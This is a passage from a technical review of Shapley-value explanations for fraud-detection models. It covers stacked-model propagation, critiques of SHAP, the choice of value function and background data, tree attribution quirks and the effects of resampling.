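- A boosted model used three features to produce a "fraud score", although they trained it to predict repayment risk because the data has no fraud labels.
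- A neural network used nine features to produce a credit score.
- A boosted "bank model" made the final prediction from these two scores and the other ten features.

In practice, the bank would send each score's credit to the company that produced the score. That company would divide the credit among its own features and send the results back. The companies would have to use the same baselines, and the bank would have to send a separate credit for each baseline because the rule applies to one baseline at a time.

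Explaining the bank model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores were among its most important inputs. Propagation showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the time since the applicant's oldest account opened, and the credit score on the time since the most recent missed payment.

The researchers explained 1,000 applications against 100 baselines. They compared G-DeepSHAP with three model-agnostic methods that had access to all three models: KernelSHAP, IME (a sampling method based on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work), and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of a case). In an ablation test, they replaced the five features with the most positive attributions and measured how far the average output fell, then replaced the five with the most negative attributions and measured how far it rose.

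| Compared with | Speed of G-DeepSHAP | Ablation result |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP and IME | several orders of magnitude faster | competitive |
| LIME | about ten times faster | much better |

The speed advantage is plausible, because G-DeepSHAP explains each model once per baseline instead of running the whole stack on thousands of coalitions. Its size depends on how many model evaluations the other methods use, and newer estimators such as OddSHAP need far fewer coalitions than KernelSHAP for the same accuracy.

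The ablation result is weaker evidence because it shows that the method found features that matter to the output, but not how close its attributions are to the exact Shapley values. Attributions of ¾ and ¼ can pass an ablation test as easily as ½ and ½. With 22 features, an exact calculation requires about 4.2 million coalitions for each of the 100 baselines. At the speed of Wu's detector, that would take about half an hour per application, so comparing the attributions with exact values on a few dozen applications would be feasible.

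Two other experiments gave similar results. In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues fed the outputs of a neural network into an XGBoost model and found that propagation did slightly better than KernelSHAP and IME in an ablation test. They suggested that sampling noise partly explained the difference. On a later stack that recognized handwritten zeros, propagation outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME, roughly matched IME, and ran about ten times faster than the model-agnostic methods.

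The results also depend on the method used inside each layer. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) compares two SHAP estimators on the same neural network, one designed for neural networks and one model-agnostic. Their feature rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. If each company in a chain chose its own estimator, the final attributions would partly reflect those choices.

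Chen and colleagues recommend their method for debugging models and for finding patterns that deserve a closer look. But for high-stakes decisions, they suggest using either a method that satisfies the axioms, run to completion, or a model that people can interpret directly. They make an exception when the models belong to different companies, because neither alternative may be possible then. The exception does not cover a bank that owns every model in its fraud stack.

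### What builders of stacks do in practice

Almalki and Masud used SHAP only to choose features, with a preliminary XGBoost model that is not part of the final detector. They explained the stack with LIME, permutation importance (how much performance drops after shuffling a feature's values), and plots of how the output changes as one feature varies. In one LIME explanation, two masked columns, C14 and V12, were the main reasons for a 98 percent probability that a payment was legitimate.

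The stack's reported accuracy of 99 percent is also unreliable. Almalki and Masud describe their test data as imbalanced, but their results list 113,934 legitimate payments and 114,017 fraudulent ones. The entire IEEE-CIS dataset contains only 20,663 frauds.

The likely cause is SMOTE, which creates artificial fraud cases by interpolating between real ones. Almalki and Masud write that they applied it before separating the test data. The dataset has 569,877 legitimate payments, and adding enough artificial frauds to match them gives 1,139,754 cases. One fifth of that, rounded up, is 227,951, the size of their test set. About 96 percent of the test frauds would then be artificial, and many would lie between real frauds that the models had seen in training.

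On a different card-fraud dataset, Mishra found that applying SMOTE before the split raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, by more than 0.15. This mistake also affects explanations. C14 had the highest permutation importance in Almalki and Masud's stack, but that ranking may partly reflect how well C14 identifies artificial frauds.

Mishra applied SMOTE only within the training data and computed SHAP values for both the stack and its base models. Discrepancies between purchase orders, delivery records and invoices were consistently among the top five features. Mishra does not name the SHAP algorithm, which makes it hard to judge the attributions for the stack. Mishra reports that the importance rankings of the top 20 features were stable, with average correlations above 0.85 between models trained on different parts of the data.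 This stability is useful, but it does not show that the rankings are correct, because a biased method can repeat the same error across models.

In *XStacking*, Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025) train the meta-learner on the base models' SHAP values instead of their predictions. With three base models and 30 features, the meta-learner would have 90 inputs instead of three. With one type of meta-learner, their method was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 classification datasets and did better on 11 of 12 regression datasets. With another type, it was at least as accurate on 14 of the 17 classification datasets.

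The extra detail clearly helps prediction, but the claim that the result is "inherently explainable" is less convincing. An explanation of the meta-learner might show that the XGBoost model's attribution to the amount raised the score. That attribution itself depends on the device, the card and every other feature that interacts with the amount, so the analyst still has to trace the credit back through another layer. The method also requires SHAP values for every payment before the stack can score it. Otherwise, a bank that investigates the top 1 percent of payments would need explanations only for those payments.

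### Attributing the score to base models

Attributions to base models can help the people who maintain the stack, though they are a poor answer for an investigator. Propagation produces them as an intermediate step. In an experiment on predicting deaths from health-survey data, Chen and colleagues combined five neural networks in three ways. A logistic-regression meta-learner relied mostly on the two most accurate networks. Unexpectedly, high predictions from one of those two lowered the stack's output when the meta-learner was a boosted model. A team that saw this in a fraud stack would have good reason to check the meta-learner for overfitting.

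Base-model attributions can also show which models to remove. In *Enhancing healthcare insurance fraud detection using explainable ensemble machine learning*, Manyike and Paepae (2026) built a stack of 12 models for a dataset of 16,000 medical claims, 5 percent of them fraudulent. They used SHAP to identify redundant models and cut the stack to seven without losing detection quality. They report a 42 percent reduction in computational complexity, which matches the share of models they removed. A low attribution does not prove that a model is redundant, because SHAP can divide credit between two similar models when either could have received it alone. Retesting the smaller stack, as they did, is therefore essential.

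Another proposal uses SHAP values to weight the votes of an ensemble's models. In *An Explainability-Driven SHAP-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Fraud Detection* (2026), three linear models score vehicle-insurance claims. Each model's weight on a claim increases with the overall size of its SHAP values, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The researchers found no significant difference in performance from equal weights, but they value the record of how much each model counted toward each decision.

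That record has drawbacks. Large SHAP values mean that the features moved a model's score a long way, but the model could still be wrong. The ensemble would also be trivial to explain if its weights were fixed, because averaging the three models' exact attributions would give exact attributions for the ensemble. But the weights vary from claim to claim, and replacing a feature changes both the scores and the weights, so the average is no longer exact. The researchers used KernelSHAP to measure each model's influence on the ensemble.

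### When a single model is enough

Some teams can avoid the problem by not stacking. In Mishra's main test on purchasing records, the stack scored 0.651 on a measure of classification quality where 1 is perfect, and LightGBM alone scored 0.634. Mishra concludes that one well-tuned boosted model may be a reasonable choice when resources are limited. Pratama and Tseng found that their stack caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a tuned random forest did, and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2 percent.

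TreeSHAP can explain either of those single models exactly, so a fraud team should consider the difficulty of explaining a stack when deciding whether to use one. If the stack catches enough additional fraud to justify that difficulty and the bank owns all the models, the team can score payments with the full stack and run a sampling estimator only on the alerts. Propagation is most useful when the explanations are for debugging or when another company holds part of the model.

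## The case against relying on Shapley values as explanations

Critics of SHAP accept that Shapley values divide a score as the axioms require. But they argue that people usually want to learn something else from an explanation, such as which features decided the outcome or what would have changed it, and that even exact Shapley values can mislead them about this.

### What linearity contributes

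In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues criticize the usual value functions, the axioms, and the poor fit between Shapley values and what people want from an explanation. They single out the linearity axiom, which they call additivity, citing a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without linearity, other rules for dividing the total become possible. One such rule gives zero to features that never change the output and splits the total equally among the rest. In the three-feature example, the amount, the new device and the foreign card would each get 0.20, instead of 0.29, 0.25 and 0.06. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but it hides how little the card matters.

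Linearity rules out the equal split and gives sensible results for models that add up separate effects. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average. Kumar and colleagues accept this but argue that Shapley values can be as uninformative for a model that multiplies features as the equal split is for a linear one. Defenders can answer that linearity lets an analyst explain an ensemble one tree at a time. That is a good reason to compute Shapley values, but it does not show that they tell investigators what they want to know.

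Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that they want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why a model's output differs from its average output. If a detector scores most payments near 0 and the rest near 1, no payment scores close to the average, so this comparison may mean little to an investigator. Comparing the payment with a single well-chosen baseline payment gives a clearer contrast.

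People are also selective about causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example of a beetle that grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because every long-winged beetle needs it, while neither mutation is essential. For a beetle with one mutation, Shapley values split the credit equally between that mutation and the temperature. That split is defensible, since this beetle needed both. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets ⅔ and each mutation gets ⅙, which matches the usual intuition that temperature is the main cause.

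### Features that could not have changed the decision

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". They compare Shapley values with logical explanations. A logical explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision regardless of the other features' values, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant to the decision.

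Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. In fraud terms, suppose a detector flags an online payment if exactly one of three security checks fails, because two or more failures usually mean a technical fault. It never flags a payment made in a shop. The payment to explain is online and passes all three checks, so the detector does not flag it.

Passing the three checks guarantees this result, whether the payment is online or in a shop. Failing any one would have caused a flag. The checks are therefore the only logical explanation, and the payment channel is irrelevant. To find the channel's Shapley value, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 combinations of features as equally likely. The table shows how the average output, where 1 means a flag, changes once the payment is known to be online.

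| Already known | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one check passed | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two checks passed | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three checks passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of ¼, so the channel gets 0.172. Each check gets −0.120, and the four values add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the average output. The channel has the largest Shapley value even though it could not have changed the decision.

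The table shows why. Being online makes a flag more likely as long as the result of at least one check is unknown, and the Shapley value averages over those situations. The dummy axiom does not apply, because the channel changes the value of some coalitions. But Marques-Silva and Huang point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promoted the method by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. A reader could easily take that to cover the channel.

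Marques-Silva and Huang also examined all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four features, at all 16 possible inputs. In 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This misranking occurred in at most a tenth of the roughly one million combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 1,664 combinations, less than 0.2 percent. The opposite error, a relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero, occurred in 12 percent of the functions. Their earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also describes this error. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of features. Trained fraud detectors are not random functions, so these frequencies do not show how often the problem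 affects real alerts.

One reply is that real payments are not spread evenly over all combinations. Suppose nine in ten payments are online and each check independently fails one time in 100. The channel's Shapley value is then 0.0015 and each check's is −0.0093, so the checks rank first. But the channel's value is still not zero, and if only half of payments are online, the channel narrowly ranks first again. More realistic background data can therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

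### The critics' own correction

Two of the critics later concluded that the problem was the value function, not the Shapley value itself. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose a value function that gives a coalition 1 if fixing its features at their given values guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise. For a numerical output, "the same" means within a chosen tolerance. They prove that, with this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

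In the online-payment example, only coalitions that contain all three checks are worth 1, so each check gets ⅓ and the channel gets 0. In the earlier three-feature example with a threshold of 0.50, the amount and the device together guarantee a fraud label if each feature has only the two values considered, so they get ½ each and the foreign card gets 0. These match the Shapley values for the label.

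The corrected scores are still Shapley values and satisfy the axioms, but they divide a different quantity. They always add up to 1, whether a payment barely passes the threshold or scores far above it, so they do not show how much each feature added to the score. They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take only polynomial time to compute.

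They also offer a correction that takes less computation. It replaces the model with one that outputs 1 when the original model's prediction matches its prediction for the case being explained, and 0 otherwise, then runs the SHAP package as usual. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. The extra running time was negligible.

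This version does not help when the only labels are fraud and legitimate, because the replacement model is then either the original classifier or that classifier with its labels swapped. In the online-payment example, the channel gets −0.172 and each check gets 0.120, so only the signs change and the channel still ranks first. A bank that wants to know which features guaranteed a fraud label would need the correction that takes more computation.

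### What attributions reveal about changes

People often read a positive attribution as advice about which way to move a feature, which can mislead them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that has one input x, which averages 0, and outputs 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is also 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has an attribution of 2. That person might think raising x further would help, but 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it.

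*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Complete means efficient. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. It means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

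The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its value in the explained case, and some of the background data lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size, built from the common ReLU units, meet this condition.

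Suppose a user wants to know whether a fraud score rises or falls as the amount increases slightly, and applies some decision rule to the attributions. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of detecting a falling score, over all models in the class whose score falls in the specified way. Let specificity be the corresponding lowest probability for models whose score rises. The theorem states that

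sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of ½, so no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing.

An example with one feature shows that a Shapley value doesn't determine how a model behaves near the case being explained. Two models use only the payment amount. Both score a $500 payment 0.60 and a $50 baseline 0.10, so the amount's Shapley value is 0.50 in both. But near $500, the first model's score rises with the amount and the second model's score falls. A third model behaves exactly like the first near $500 but scores the baseline 0.90, so the amount's Shapley value is −0.30. Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this construction in their proof. They can combine any attribution with any behavior near the case by adjusting the model farther away.

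This result concerns the worst case and does not show that attributions are useless for a particular trained model. It covers interventional SHAP values but not conditional ones, and it does not strictly cover tree ensembles, whose scores change in steps instead of along straight lines. But trees can reproduce the $500 example with a few small steps, so switching to a forest does not avoid the problem.

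Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and, in a second test, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular tasks, LIME and the gradient (the output's slope at the case itself) did much better. The tests did not include any tree ensembles, and the gradient would not help with one, because a tree ensemble's output is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

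Replacing SHAP with another method built on similar axioms may not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

The best reply is to claim less for SHAP. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, so an attribution has meaning only relative to its value function and reference cases. On this view, 0.50 is correct for both of the models that score the baseline 0.10, because it is the difference between their scores for a $500 payment and a $50 one. It does not describe how either model scores a $510 payment. This defense works only if the people who read the explanation understand that limit. It also does not protect them from a dishonest developer, who can deliberately build a model whose SHAP explanations are misleading.

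To find out how changing the inputs would affect the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to ten features affect the output, detecting more than 90 percent of real effects with no false alarms. At the speed of Wu's detector, those runs would take less than a tenth of a second. However, the guarantee assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and trees violate this assumption because their output jumps at every split.

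With trees, though, an analyst can get an exact answer for one feature at a time. The score can change only when a feature crosses a threshold used in some split, so one run per interval between thresholds is enough. Wu's 500 trees have at most 63,500 splits, so checking every possible change to each feature on its own would take about 0.3 seconds per payment. An investigator who wants to know whether a smaller amount would have prevented an alert should get this calculation instead of a Shapley value.

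### When interactions mislead

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) identifies generalized additive models as a class for which Shapley values are much easier to interpret. Such a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature. The functions can be curved or have steps, but no feature changes the effect of another. Analysts can plot each function and see the whole model.

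Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers these functions exactly, even when the features are correlated, whereas conditional SHAP does so only when the features are independent. If an analyst plots the amount's SHAP value against the amount for many payments, the points trace the amount's function, shifted up or down by a constant. Such a plot also reduces the problem identified by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns the attributions for a single case. The two models that both give 0.50 at $500 would produce visibly different curves.

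When features interact, the points scatter around a curve because the attribution for a payment's amount also includes its share of joint effects, which depend on the payment's other features. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the attributions alone cannot show whether a model relies on separate effects or complicated combinations.

Interactions can cancel out in a feature's Shapley value. Suppose a new device has no effect by itself, raises the score by 0.20 when combined with a large amount, and lowers it by 0.20 when combined with an established account. For a payment with all three, the device gets half of each effect, 0.10 and −0.10, for a total of zero. An investigator might conclude that the device does not matter, although it would raise the score by 0.20 if the account were new.

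Scatter in the plot is therefore a useful warning. Bordt and von Luxburg also propose n-Shapley Values, which report the joint effects of up to n features separately instead of dividing them among the features. These values show much more but are harder to read and estimate. In one test, a million samples at most were enough to measure a three-feature effect precisely. A seven-feature effect was detectable, but a precise measurement would have required far more samples.

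### Using an interpretable model instead

Some critics would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read directly. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) argue from the Rashomon effect, the observation that many different models often predict almost equally well. If one of them is simple, a bank can choose it and lose very little accuracy.

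The same effect weakens any explanation that people treat as a fact about fraud in general. Equally accurate models may rank correlated features in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. Any ranking must be wrong about one of the models, change from model to model, or leave some features unranked. An interpretable model has the same limitation, because it shows exactly how one model works, while an equally accurate alternative might rely on different features.

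Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models with boosted trees, random forests and a nearest-neighbor method on four small datasets. The additive models did fairly well, but on the more complex datasets a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg cite reports that additive models match that accuracy on many datasets once two-feature effects are added. None of the four datasets concerned card fraud, where a small loss in accuracy could mean many missed frauds, so a bank would have to measure the loss on its own payments.

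A bank can try this without giving up boosting. If every tree makes only one split, each tree uses a single feature, and the boosted model's log-odds are an additive model. TreeSHAP then recovers its functions exactly. Allowing two splits along each path adds only two-feature effects. Standard boosting software can train such a model. However, the model is only as readable as its features, and most of the IEEE-CIS columns are masked.

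Finding the best simple model is harder. Vidal and Ferry explain that choosing the best small set of features is NP-hard, even for a linear model. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. One recent method for linear models handles up to 100,000 features, but with thousands of training cases, while IEEE-CIS has more than half a million.

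### Logical explanations and counterfactuals

A bank that keeps its ensemble can use logical explanations to find which features guarantee a label. One way to compute them is to fix every feature at its value, then release the features one at a time, fixing a feature again if releasing it breaks the guarantee. With 432 features, this takes 432 checks.

Each check must rule out every combination of values that the released features could take. For an ensemble that outputs a label, this can be as hard as proving that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. Marques-Silva and Huang note that automated reasoning programs can do such checks, and that faster methods exist for some kinds of model. The guarantee is also so strict that one possible exception is enough to require another feature, even if no real payment would look like it. The list may be long, and it does not show how much each feature matters.

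Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have produced a different decision. In the three-feature example with a threshold of 0.50, replacing the large amount lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.10, and replacing the new device lowers it to 0.14, so either change would have prevented the fraud label. Replacing the foreign card lowers it only to 0.50, which still counts as fraud. This answers a practical question directly, but the two successful changes are equally valid, so someone has to decide which to report.

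The 0.3-second search through Wu's trees is enough for changes to a single feature. Searching every pair of features the same way could require 2 billion runs, or about two and a half hours per payment, and larger combinations would take far longer. Vidal and Ferry describe the search for small, plausible changes as an optimization problem, which solvers can handle without trying every combination. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so a bank would need to test how long the search takes on its own ensemble before promising a counterfactual for every alert.

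## What should replace a missing feature, in fraud classifiers and in anomaly detectors

The critics who corrected SHAP kept the Shapley formula and changed the value function, which Shapley's axioms do not specify. The same payment, scored by the same model, can therefore have several sets of Shapley values, all exact and consistent with the axioms. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution.

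### One payment, two answers

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example that shows how the two main candidates differ. In fraud terms, a detector outputs x₁, which is 1 if the card and the billing address are from different countries and 0 otherwise. A second column, x₂, is an exact copy of x₁, and the detector ignores it. Half of all payments have 1 in both columns and half have 0 in both. The payment to explain has 1 in both.

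| Features kept | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to x₁** | **½** | **¼** |
| **Attribution to x₂** | **0** | **¼** |

The two columns of the table differ only where x₂ is the sole feature kept. There, the interventional value function draws x₁ from all payments, half of which have x₁ = 1. The conditional value function draws x₁ only from payments with the same x₂, all of which have x₁ = 1.

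A second detector that outputs x₂ and ignores x₁ gives every real payment the same score as the original. Its interventional values are 0 and ½, the reverse of the original's, while its conditional values are still ¼ and ¼. An engineer who wants to know which data feed could break the detector needs the interventional values, but which of two identical columns the detector uses doesn't matter to an investigator who wants to know what is suspicious about the payment.

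### The case for breaking the correlations

Janzing and colleagues argue that people confuse the features of a real payment with the model's inputs. A new device often comes with a new location in real payments, but an analyst can change one input to the model and leave the rest alone. To measure an input's causal effect on the output, the analyst should set that input and let the others keep their usual distribution, as the interventional value function does. This requires no knowledge of what causes fraud.

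Lundberg and Lee's paper used the interventional calculation only to approximate conditional values. Janzing and colleagues think that calculation was the right target, and that trying to improve it by modeling correlations between features is a mistake.

Their numerical tests support interventional values less than they seem to. The tests used linear models, some with random coefficients and some fitted to smartphone sensor data, and compared each attribution with the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. Interventional values came closer, but for a linear model that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the comparison was bound to favor them.

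Sundararajan and Najmi also favor filling in missing features from baselines. In their y² example, a feature that the model does not use receives credit, and they found the same problem in real data. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

The equal split in that example can also spread to every feature if no other case shares any of a case's exact values. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the patients' records was enough to cause this. Treating near matches as matches prevents it, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

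### The case for respecting them

The main objection to interventional values is that they rely on payments that could not exist. Suppose one column counts a card's payments today and another counts its payments this week. Keeping one and replacing the other can produce a card with nine payments today and two this week. The training data contains no such case, so training does not constrain the detector's score for it.

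Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP fills in missing features as if features were independent, which they rarely are, and that the results can be very wrong even for a linear model. They defend the conditional definition partly because it gives the estimate of the model's output with the lowest expected squared error when only the features in the coalition are known. But they measure accuracy against conditional Shapley values, while Janzing and colleagues measure it against interventional ones, so neither set of tests can show which definition is better.

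Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) provide more independent evidence in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data, but the average interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both models. A bank that audits only with interventional values could therefore clear a model that has learned to infer sex from other columns.

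They also compared both kinds of value with the effect of retraining. A random forest used ten yes-or-no features to predict whether people had taken LSD. The researchers trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The original forest's conditional values agreed with these gains.

With ten yes-or-no features, the researchers could estimate the conditional averages directly from the data. That isn't feasible for the 432 columns of IEEE-CIS, because very few payments agree on more than a handful of them. Aas and colleagues instead assume the features follow a particular distribution or give more weight to similar training cases. Frye and colleagues train a model either to fill in missing features or to predict v(S) directly. In each case, the errors of the extra model become errors in the explanation.

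Grouping features sometimes avoids the dispute. In the copied-column example, an analyst who treats x₁ and x₂ as one feature gets ½ for it with either value function. Aas and colleagues similarly propose presenting the combined attribution of features that depend on each other. For IEEE-CIS, the winning Kaggle team's groups of correlated V columns would be a natural starting point. The two value functions agree exactly only if each group is independent of the others, but grouping at least keeps credit from being split among near-copies.

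### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each value function is right for some purposes and tests this with one example for each.

The first concerns loans from the lending site LendingClub, where a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. That ranking would be more useful to applicants who want to know which inputs to change, although the linear model nearly guarantees this result, as it did in Janzing and colleagues' tests.

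The other example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The aim was to learn about the patients, and a gene left out of the model could still be one of the causes.

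Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight, and therefore credit, across correlated features. So a fraud team that wants to learn how criminals behave can change the model instead of the value function.

Neither value function accounts for causal relationships among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes one that does, and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. It could distinguish a new device's direct effect on a fraud score from the effect that arises because thieves with new devices also spend more. But the analyst has to supply at least a partial causal order, and nobody outside Vesta can do that for 339 masked columns.

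### Two identical functions with different explanations

The path-dependent value function is convenient because it needs no background data, but Filom and colleagues (2023) found in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that its attributions can differ between two trees that compute the same function.

In fraud terms, suppose a model gives any payment from a new device a score of 2.03. For a familiar device, it scores small payments 1 and large ones 2. The training data has these shares:

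| | Small amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 33% | 1% |
| Familiar device | 27% | 39% |

Two trees score every payment identically, but one splits on the device first and the other splits on the amount first. The payment to explain is small and comes from a familiar device. It scores 1, and the average score is 1.74.

| Attribution | Amount | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, device first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
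| Path-dependent, amount first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The difference comes from how each tree handles a missing amount. In the tree that splits on the device first, only payments from familiar devices reach the amount split, and 59 percent of those are large, so the coalition with only the device gets a value of 1.59. The other tree splits on the amount first, using all payments, of which 40 percent are large, so the same coalition gets 1.40.

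Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees would be almost equally good by a training algorithm's criterion. Chance could largely determine which tree a bank gets, and for 27 percent of payments, the choice of tree would determine whether the amount or the device appears as the main reason for the low score.

An ensemble of hundreds of trees may average out some of these differences, but probably not all. In the drug-use forest, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP gave the most predictive feature more credit than the interventional calculation did, and gave the others somewhat less. They explain that this happens because trees tend to split on predictive features first, and TreeSHAP favors features that appear early.

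By default, CatBoost trees apply the same split at every node on a level. Filom and colleagues use this symmetry to compute interventional values from the share of training cases at each leaf, so CatBoost users can take the whole training set as the background without passing it through the model again.

### Compared with which payments?

An analyst who chooses interventional values still has to choose the background data. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* points out that a Shapley value depends on the data distribution as well as on the model and the case. For fraud, the obvious candidates are all payments, legitimate payments and fraudulent payments, and the choice depends on which question the analyst wants to answer.

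Suppose that, in the three-feature detector's data, every legitimate payment matches the earlier baseline, which scores 0.02, and every known fraud is a large payment from a new device with a domestic card, which scores 0.50. The payment to explain is again the large payment from a new device with a foreign card, which scores 0.62.

| Background | Average score | Amount | Device | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
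| Legitimate payments | 0.02 | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.060 |
| All payments, 3.5% fraud | 0.037 | 0.280 | 0.241 | 0.062 |
| Resampled, 50% fraud | 0.26 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.090 |
| Fraudulent payments | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |

If the background is legitimate payments, the attributions explain why the detector scores this payment differently from a legitimate one, which is usually what an investigator wants to know about an alert. If the background is all payments, they explain why the score is above average. If it is fraudulent payments, they explain how this payment differs from known frauds, which could help a team notice a new method of attack. The amount and the device receive zero attribution in that comparison because every known fraud shares them. An investigator who did not know the background could conclude that they did not contribute to the alert.

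Interventional attributions are averages over the background cases, so the two middle rows are weighted averages of the top and bottom ones. When only 3.5 percent of payments are fraudulent, a random background gives nearly the same attributions as a background of legitimate payments. A team that wants a comparison with fraud has to select fraud cases for the background deliberately.

A narrower background can be even more useful. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* describes a model of 15-year mortality in which age and sex dominated the explanation for a 74-year-old man when the background was the general population. When the background was other older men, his sex had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. The researchers suggest using clusters based on meaningful features that people cannot change. A fraud team could compare a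 payment with others for the same product, or with the customer's own history. Such a background also produces fewer impossible combinations, because its cases are more alike.

### What resampling changes

Fraud teams often add copies of fraud cases, or artificial ones made with SMOTE, to increase the share of fraud in the training data. If an analyst then draws the background from that data, half of it may be fraud. In the table above, this halves the attributions to the amount and the device and raises the card's by half. With SMOTE, an artificial case halfway between two real frauds may also have values that no payment could have, such as 2.5 previous purchases.

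Drawing the background from the original data fixes this for interventional SHAP values but not for path-dependent ones, which weight each branch by its share of the training data.

Resampling also changes the model. If a team copies fraud cases until their share rises from 3.5 to 50 percent, a model that fits the new data perfectly gives every payment log-odds about 3.3, or ln(0.965/0.035), higher than a model that fits the original data perfectly. The log-odds attributions don't change if the background stays the same, because the constant raises the payment's output and the average output equally.

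Resampling does change attributions of the probability. In the earlier log-odds example, a new device had an attribution of 0.03 when the amount was ordinary. After resampling, the same device raises the probability from 0.34 to 0.58, an attribution of 0.24, although the evidence of fraud is the same. A real model will also grow different trees on the resampled data, so its log-odds attributions will shift somewhat too, but a team that resamples still has good reason to explain log-odds.

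### Isolation forests

Detectors that learn without fraud labels raise the same questions, and the output itself needs more care. If h is the number of splits that an isolation forest needs to separate a case in one tree, the anomaly score is

s = 2^(−E[h]/c)

where E[h] is the average over the trees and c is the average number of splits expected for a sample of the size that each tree uses. A case that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and a case that separates almost immediately scores close to 1.

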